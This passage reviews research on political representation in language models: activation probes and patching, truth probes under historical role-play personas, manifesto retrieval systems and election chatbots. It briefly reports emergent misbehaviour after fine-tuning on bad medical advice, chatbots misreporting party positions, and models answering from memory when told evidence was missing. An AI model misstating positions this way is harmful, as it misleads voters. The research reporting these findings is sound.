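Suppose the survey distances between three groups are 0.05 for A and B, 0.15 for B and C, and 0.20 for A and C. If the activation distances are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06, the two rankings are identical and their rank correlation is 1. The model then accurately represents which groups think alike, but these distances don't show what any group thinks about a particular question.

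Robbani compared the distances at 1,089 places in the model. After correction for picking the best of so many places, the correlation reached 0.63 for groups defined by age and party. One attention head in layer 11 matched the survey distances for all six combinations of attributes, though only weakly for race and religion.

The model's answers hardly reflected this map. When the researcher replaced the entire identity in the prompt, the predicted answers moved by an average of 0.004 on a distance scale, compared with a typical error of about 0.37. On one question, the real gap between 18- to 29-year-olds and 50- to 64-year-olds was 11 percentage points, but swapping the persona moved the model's answer by only 1.7 points. The answers of an instruction-tuned version of Mistral moved slightly more, by 3.9% of its error.

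Robbani used activation patching to test whether the map influences the answers at all. He copied activations from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another, then checked whether the answer moved towards the first group's real opinions. The next table shows the results of copying activations from all 32 heads in layer 11, on different questions from those used for the 0.004 average.

| Attributes that define the groups | Match between map and survey | Effect of swapping the whole identity | p-value for copying layer 11 |
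|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.63 | 0.0165 | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.58 | 0.0194 | 0.234 |
| Religion and party | 0.52 | 0.0020 | 0.150 |
| Race and party | 0.52 | 0.0032 | 0.114 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30 | 0.0176 | 0.002 |
| Race and religion | 0.21 | 0.0026 | 0.267 |

Only the result for race and ideology remained significant after correction for multiple tests, although its map was one of the two least accurate. An accurate map therefore did not guarantee that the answers depended on it. Copying only the best head never helped. For race and religion, it moved the answers slightly away from the target group's real opinions on average, and it did worse than copying randomly chosen heads in all 12 pairs of groups tested. Choosing where to steer based on a probe's accuracy could therefore make the model's answers less faithful to the group's opinions.

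Robbani patched only one layer at a time, so the model might still use the same information stored in other layers. Robbani also read the answers from the model's probabilities for option letters. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found that these probabilities reflect what the model itself would answer, while percentages that the model writes out come closer to the distribution of human opinion. Robbani didn't test written percentages or free text, where a persona might have a larger effect.

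### Reading a group's opinions from activations

Researchers can read a model's activations directly to look for information its answers don't show. *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, 2026) used probes on activations to estimate the opinions of 22 American demographic groups. The probes' estimates were 52% to 66% closer to the groups' real survey answers than the models' own outputs were. Fine-tuning gave about the same improvement but took nearly 300 times as much computation.

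They traced the gap to the unembedding, the last step in the model, which turns the final activations r into a score for each possible token. The choice between answers A and B depends on:

log [p(A) / p(B)] = (u_A − u_B) · r

The vectors u_A and u_B are the unembedding weights for answers A and B. Suppose u_A − u_B is (1, 0), and the final activations are (0.4, 2) for one party and (0.4, −2) for another. A probe can easily separate the parties by the second number. But that number is multiplied by zero in the comparison between A and B, so the model chooses A with a probability of 60% for both parties.

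Jahanparast and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to find features in the attention heads that respond to particular groups. Changing these features moved the models' answers toward or away from a group's opinions, so some information about groups can influence the output when an intervention targets the right features.

A probe that predicts survey answers well may still have learned little about groups. Robbani trained probes on Mistral's activations and compared them with a method that predicts a group's answers by averaging the real answers of all the other groups. Lower distances mean better predictions.

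| Method | Distance from real answers, groups by age and party |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 0.300 |
| Best probe | 0.211 |
| Average of the other groups' real answers | 0.133 |

The probe beat the model's answers but lost clearly to the simple average. Its rankings of groups on a particular question correlated with the real rankings at only 0.02 to 0.07, when reliable survey data would allow more than 0.8. Most of the probe's improvement therefore came from predicting how Americans in general answer a question, not from telling groups apart. The gains that Jahanparast and colleagues report need the same comparison before anyone treats them as knowledge of group differences.

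The average requires real survey answers to the same question, so it can't help with a question no survey has asked, but a probe in principle could. *Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on forecasts for six national elections, with seven models and more than 24 million combinations of settings. Forecasts from the activations were sometimes, but not always, better than forecasts from the outputs.

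### Whether role-play changes what a model represents as true

Parties disagree about facts as well as values. A model playing a party member may repeat a false claim popular in that party, but the persona might change only the model's text, or it might also change how the model represents the claim internally. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* using historical characters, since historians know which false ideas people of a given era accepted. For example, someone like Charles Darwin would probably have believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether.

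The study covered ten historical figures and five generic characters from similar eras. For each, the researchers prepared 120 false statements the character would have accepted and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They measured the model's internal response with a truth probe, trained on 1,600 plain statements to separate true from false. False statements score 0 on average and true ones score 1.

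They created the personas in four ways:

1. A system prompt described the character's identity, era, style and knowledge.
2. The prompt contained up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the first person, without naming the character.
3. Persona fine-tuning trained an adapter on 300 questions with answers in the character's voice.
4. Character training started from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. The researchers trained the model with DPO to prefer answers that fit it over the model's own ordinary answers, and then fine-tuned it on self-descriptions written in character.

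Llama 3.3 70B's answers fitted the character's identity 100% of the time with a system prompt and 98.4% of the time after persona fine-tuning. But neither method raised the scores of the character's false beliefs into the range of true statements. After persona fine-tuning, these beliefs scored 0.43 on average, 0.05 higher than before. True claims that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86.

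All four methods lowered the scores of false statements, but by less when the persona would have believed them. The model's activations therefore reflected the persona's point of view to some extent, even though the probe still classified these statements as false.

The researchers also tested how firmly the models held to the false claims. They put a claim into a model's reply, then either challenged the claim or asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on it.

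| Model and test | Persona fine-tuning | Character training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, defended the claim | 14.2% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoned from the claim | 34.5% | 70.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B, defended the claim | 17.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B, reasoned from the claim | 26.4% | 53.8% |

After persona fine-tuning, the models often withdrew the claim while still speaking as the character. Character training made the personas much more stubborn and, in the larger model, produced a clearer internal change. It raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by 0.20 more than those of other false statements, while persona fine-tuning produced no such difference. The character-trained Llama also denied modern facts more often than the original model, by 37.5 percentage points.

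Training that isn't meant to create a character can also shift these scores. The researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which is known to make models misbehave on unrelated topics. In Llama, this raised the scores of false statements denying or endorsing historical atrocities by 0.28, much more than persona fine-tuning raised the scores of the characters' beliefs.

The truth probe may respond to how plausible or familiar a statement is, not only to whether it is true. Its scores helped predict which claims a model would defend, but only weakly, with a correlation of 0.21. The results are therefore more reliable where the probe and the model's behaviour agree, as they do for persona fine-tuning and for character training in the larger model.

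If these findings extend to politics, a prompted or lightly fine-tuned party persona would repeat its party's factual claims but give them up easily when challenged. Character training would make it keep them, which suits a simulated debate but is risky in a tool that informs voters. The study doesn't cover value judgments, such as whether taxes are too high, because they have no correct answer for a truth probe to measure them against.

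A different probe suggests that a model's own stance on such questions also persists when the model is asked to take the other side. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) had models choose a side on moral and practical questions, then trained probes to detect whether a user's request agreed with that choice. The probes performed well above chance in every open model tested, whether the model was advocating a position, discussing a hypothetical case or advising someone. They also worked on topics missing from their training data. The result was clearest for the most compliant model, so a model that readily writes what the user wants may still represent the request as opposed to its default stance.

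### How far results from small open models carry over

All the steering experiments on political stance described here used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some of their findings are likely to hold more widely, because researchers have found readable political or demographic information in several families of models, usually strongest from the middle layers onwards. Robbani's map reappeared in Qwen3-8B, but the best head was in layer 33 instead of layer 11, so a vector taken from one model can't simply be copied into another.

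The effects of steering are less likely to carry over to other models. They differ even between the base and instruction-tuned versions of one small model, and *The Amplifying Mirror* warns that larger models may spread partisanship over several layers or resist the intervention. The patching results come from Mistral-7B alone. Of the main experiments here, only the role-play study included a 70-billion-parameter model, and size made a difference in that study. The developers of leading commercial models such as GPT and Claude don't release the weights, so outside researchers can't run these tests on them and users can't steer them through activations.

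The number of parties could matter as much as model size. Most of this work reduces American politics to a single line. Kim and colleagues suggest that less polarised countries may need a shape with an extreme political perspective at each corner. Four Swiss parties would need up to three directions, because the differences between four party averages can span three dimensions. Nourji (2026) has begun to look for a left-right direction in the European Parliament, but that still places all parties on one line.

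The steering experiments provide evidence that a model's text can be made to sound more liberal or conservative, but none of them compared that text with a party's recorded position on each issue. Smartvote would make this comparison possible. A researcher could calculate a direction for each Swiss party from its candidates' comments, steer an open model along it, and compare the model's positions on new issues with the candidates' own answers. Repeating the test with only the party's name in the prompt would show whether changing the activations improves the match.

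## Supplying party documents at answer time

Unlike steering through activations, supplying documents changes only the prompt, so it also works with commercial models. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of texts for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. The condition m then consists of the party's name and the retrieved passages d₁ to dₖ:

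p(y | q, party, d₁, …, dₖ)

### One question, with and without an answer in the manifesto

A RAG system for a manifesto works in four steps:

1. Split the manifesto into passages that each cover one topic. *Digital Pantheon*, for example, starts a new passage at every formal heading and otherwise has a model judge whether the next block of text continues the same topic.
2. Convert each passage into an embedding and store it with its page number.
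3. Convert the user's question into an embedding and rank the passages by their similarity to it.
4. Put the closest passages in the prompt, and tell the model to answer from them, cite them and say so if they contain no answer.

Suppose a user asks whether a party wants to keep supplying Ukraine with weapons. The system accepts at most three passages, each with a similarity of at least 0.5. The manifesto and scores in this example are invented.

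| Passage | Similarity | In the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| "We will continue to supply Ukraine with weapons." | 0.84 | Yes |
| "Europe needs a lasting peace with secure borders." | 0.61 | Yes |
| "We will raise defence spending to 3% of GDP." | 0.55 | Yes |
| "We will build 100,000 homes a year." | 0.08 | No |

The model can answer that the party would continue deliveries, and the user can check the cited passage. If the manifesto lacked the first passage, the model would still receive the two about peace and defence spending. It should then answer that the manifesto discusses both subjects but states no position on weapons for Ukraine. If it inferred support from the defence spending, it would be inventing a position, even though it could cite a real passage. If no passage scores 0.5, the program can decline to answer without calling the model.

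As with other embedding-based scores, a promise to stop the deliveries would probably score about as high as one to continue them, so the model still has to read the passage correctly.

### Voting advice from memory

Atkinson and Saproza studied Gemini 3 Flash using a prompt that contained voters' views on three issues but no manifestos or other party documents.

Atkinson and Saproza compared Gemini's advice with how the 6,022 Germans had actually voted. Gemini recommended a party closer to the voter's views in just over half of cases, the same party in just over a third, and a more distant one in just over 12%. The average gain was equivalent to moving about 1.5 points closer on an 11-point scale for an issue of the highest importance. The predicted gain was 43% larger for voters with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. However, some gain was to be expected, because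 people choose parties for many reasons and this measure counts only the three issues that Gemini received.

The comparison with the standard matching model was less favourable. Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of voters, compared with the matching model's 19%, and the left-wing Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5%. It also almost never recommended the BSW, a new party that combines left-wing economics with restrictive views on immigration. Gemini usually chose a party on the correct side of the political spectrum, but often the wrong one. Most of the extra AfD recommendations, for example, went to voters whom the matching model had assigned to the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP.

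Chance doesn't explain the pattern, because a second run produced nearly the same totals. One possible cause is that the AfD appears more often in the training data. Repeating the test with the parties' positions in the prompt would show whether the model's errors about those positions contributed.

### Finding the passage and reading it

Party documents can correct a model's beliefs about parties if the system finds the right documents. Chalkidis (2024), in *Investigating LLMs as Voting Assistants via Contextual Augmentation*, tested this on 27 parties and 30 statements from a voting advice application for the European election. The scores measure how often two open models correctly predicted whether a party agreed with a statement.

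| Added to the party's name | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76% | 82% |
| The model's own summary of the party and its likely view | 77% | 84% |
| Results of an automatic web search | About 84% | About 85% |
| A passage chosen by experts | 91% | 91% |

Given the experts' passages, Mistral did as well as the larger Mixtral. Web search improved Mistral's accuracy about half as much as those passages did, and Mixtral's only a third as much. Mixtral gained almost as much from writing out information it had learned in training as it did from web search. For the European-level parties, searching their manifestos instead of the web raised Mixtral's accuracy by only another 1.5 points. Chalkidis found that the retrieved paragraphs weren't always relevant, so finding the right text was a bigger obstacle than interpreting it.

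Newer models read clear passages almost perfectly. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) left out the search and gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash passages about party positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. The passages were based on 485 explanations that parties had written for voting advice applications. Three smaller models then judged whether each answer was accurate and neutral, and whether its confidence matched the evidence.

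| Passage in the prompt | What a good answer does | Average score, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | States the position | 97% |
| Clear, but among four distracting passages | States the position | Within 1 point of 97% |
| Replaced by an opposing party's position | Reports what the passage says | Within 1 point of 97% |
| Missing | Says there is no evidence | 86% |
| Vague | Says the passage doesn't settle the question | 85% |
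| Accompanied by a contradictory passage | Reports both positions | 80% |

The models generally followed the replacement passages, even when these attributed a rival's view to the party. When a party changes its policy, a developer can therefore replace a file instead of retraining the model. This also helps with small parties, since one manifesto can supply positions that rarely appear in training data. But the replacement passages were unusually easy to read, because each began with a sentence such as "[Party] supports this measure", and few manifestos are that direct.

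### Missing, vague and contradictory evidence

When the passage was missing, GPT-5.4 always declined to answer. Claude and Qwen nearly always said it was missing but sometimes answered from memory anyway. These answers matched the party's real position 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen, so they were often useful. But users can't check them against a document, and remembered positions go out of date.

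The models had more trouble with vague passages. For example, Peters and colleagues had a model rewrite the CDU/CSU's support for Ukraine to call the issue a top priority without saying whether the party backed military aid. For the vague German passages, the models pointed out the lack of a clear position only 61% of the time. When two passages conflicted, GPT and Qwen often adopted the first one in the German test, but not in the Dutch test.

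For the BSW, the models tended to merge conflicting passages into a compromise. Peters and colleagues suggest that a model with little prior information about a party may fail to detect the conflict. If so, supplying documents doesn't fully make up for a party's absence from the training data.

### Election chatbots in use

Public chatbots have to find the relevant passage as well as read it. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025) tested two chatbots before the 2025 German election, wahl.chat, which ran on GPT-4 models, and WAHLWEISE, which ran on Llama. The study asked both about five parties' positions on the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements and compared the replies with the parties' own answers. The replies differed in 25% of cases for wahl.chat and 54% for WAHLWEISE. In 5.5% of cases, wahl.chat reported the opposite of the party's position.

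The figure for WAHLWEISE probably overstates its errors, because Dormuth and colleagues counted refusals and replies of "no clear position" as neutral. A chatbot that correctly said that a manifesto didn't address a question would therefore lose marks whenever the party had agreed or disagreed in the Wahl-O-Mat. According to heise online's *Electorally*, WAHLWEISE's developers didn't always find answers to Wahl-O-Mat questions in the manifestos.

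Other errors are clear. The FDP supports allowing new heating systems that run entirely on fossil fuels, but wahl.chat inferred from the party's enthusiasm for climate-friendly technology that it might oppose this. WAHLWEISE found no clear position from the centre-left SPD on military aid for Ukraine, although the party explicitly supports it in its manifesto; the search may have missed the passage.

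The wording of the question also mattered. When the prompt offered only agreement or disagreement, WAHLWEISE reported opposition in 99 cases where it had previously reported neutrality (84) or agreement (15). A yes-or-no question can therefore make a party appear opposed to something its manifesto doesn't mention.

Developers can reduce such errors by making a chatbot decline to answer more often, but this makes it less helpful. PyCon DE's *Electify* reports this trade-off in its manifesto chatbot for the 2024 European election. In the example about weapons for Ukraine, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 would remove the two passages that invite a wrong inference, but it could also remove a relevant passage with unusual wording.

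In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025) gave 331 Germans an election chatbot without retrieval, and many said the lack of information about its sources was a reason not to trust it. But a citation only helps if it is correct, and Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable* found that general chatbots often gave broken links and incorrect sources. A RAG system can avoid broken links by attaching the stored page number itself, but the user still has to check whether the page supports the claim.

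Despite these problems, such tools can inform people. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) reports that a RAG chatbot taught users about party positions without changing how they rated the parties.

### What a manifesto leaves out

Even a perfect summary of a manifesto describes only what a party promised, which may differ from what it does. In *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents*, Moghimifar, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare governing parties' manifestos with their coalition agreements in six countries. In the Netherlands in 2012, only 7% of the liberal VVD's statements and 6% of Labour's made it into the agreement in full. With partial matches included, the figures were 53% and 47%.

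Adding voting records gives a fuller picture of a party's positions. *wahl.chat*, a chatbot built by students at the Technical University of Munich, by its own description also compares parties' statements with their votes in parliament. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, builds a separate agent for each Swiss lawmaker from their legislative record, then combines the agents by party. This design can represent disagreements within a party that don't appear in its manifesto.

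The model's default stance can also affect the answer. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots on issues in the Swedish election and found that their output tended towards the position of the largest party, the Social Democrats. When the prompt includes documents, the default stance seems to affect tone more than position. Peters and colleagues found that the models, especially GPT, softened parties' language. Replacing party names with neutral labels reduced this softening most for the AfD, so the party's name seems to have contributed to it. However, the researchers' rewriting had more than doubled the frequency of words such as "absolutely" and "massively", so some of the softening may have brought the text closer to the party's original wording. In a loop that summarises several parties' answers, a second model could soften them again.

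### Partisan agents with manifestos

*Digital Pantheon* simulated coalition talks between versions of Gemma 3 27B, each trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO to speak in the voice of a Flemish party. It also used retrieval, which was meant to keep each agent's claims within its party's manifesto. On each turn, an agent received at most five passages from its party's own store.

The simulation covered the three parties that formed the Flemish government in 2019: the nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld. It therefore predicted only what the parties would agree on, not who would govern. For each of 22 policy areas, the agents presented their positions, and a formateur (the leader of coalition talks) drafted an agreement and refined it over four rounds. The N-VA's model played the formateur. It received a measure of each party's voting power and instructions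 to act as a neutral broker.

Another model, Qwen3.6 27B, traced each clause back through the parties' opening statements to their manifestos, then looked for it in the real agreement. Three runs produced 2,629 classified clauses.

| Origin of the clause | Share of clauses | Fully in the real agreement | Partly | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manifesto, kept intact | 43.7% | 13.9% | 38.9% | 47.2% |
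| A manifesto, but weakened | 13.7% | 4.5% | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| A combination of manifestos | 13.7% | 14.2% | 44.7% | 41.1% |
| An opening statement, but no manifesto | 6.8% | 5.6% | 35.2% | 59.2% |
| Neither | 22.1% | 4.0% | 20.7% | 75.4% |

Even with retrieval, 29% of the agents' clauses had no basis in a manifesto. A guarantee against forced school mergers came word for word from the N-VA's manifesto, but a target of spending 1.15% of national income on education wasn't in any of them. Tracing clauses to the manifestos helps catch such inventions, because clauses without a source were much less likely to appear in the real agreement.

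Overall, 9.9% of the clauses were fully present in the real agreement and 35.9% were partly present. Many partial matches had the right general commitment but added an invented budget or deadline. Some clauses contradicted the real agreement. In one, the simulated parties made the means test for social housing voluntary, while the real parties made it compulsory.

The study also scored each party's influence, giving 3 points for an intact clause, 2 for a weakened one and 1 for a share in a combined one. The N-VA received 40.0% of the points with 50.0% of the coalition's seats, CD&V 31.8% with 27.1%, and Open Vld 28.2% with 22.9%. The parties ranked in this order by points in every run. The N-VA's lead is weak evidence of realistic bargaining, because the model representing the N-VA drafted the agreement and had information about each party's power.

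Nobody checked Qwen's labels by hand, and the study didn't test retrieval and the training separately. Gemma 3 dates from 2025, so its training data may already have included text about the real agreement.

The study also lacks a simple baseline that copies promises from the manifestos without negotiation. In the Dutch data from Moghimifar and colleagues, about half of the governing parties' promises reached the coalition agreement at least in part. That is close to the 53% for *Digital Pantheon*'s intact clauses, although the countries and labelling models differ. Copying might therefore have predicted the Flemish agreement about as well as the simulated talks did.
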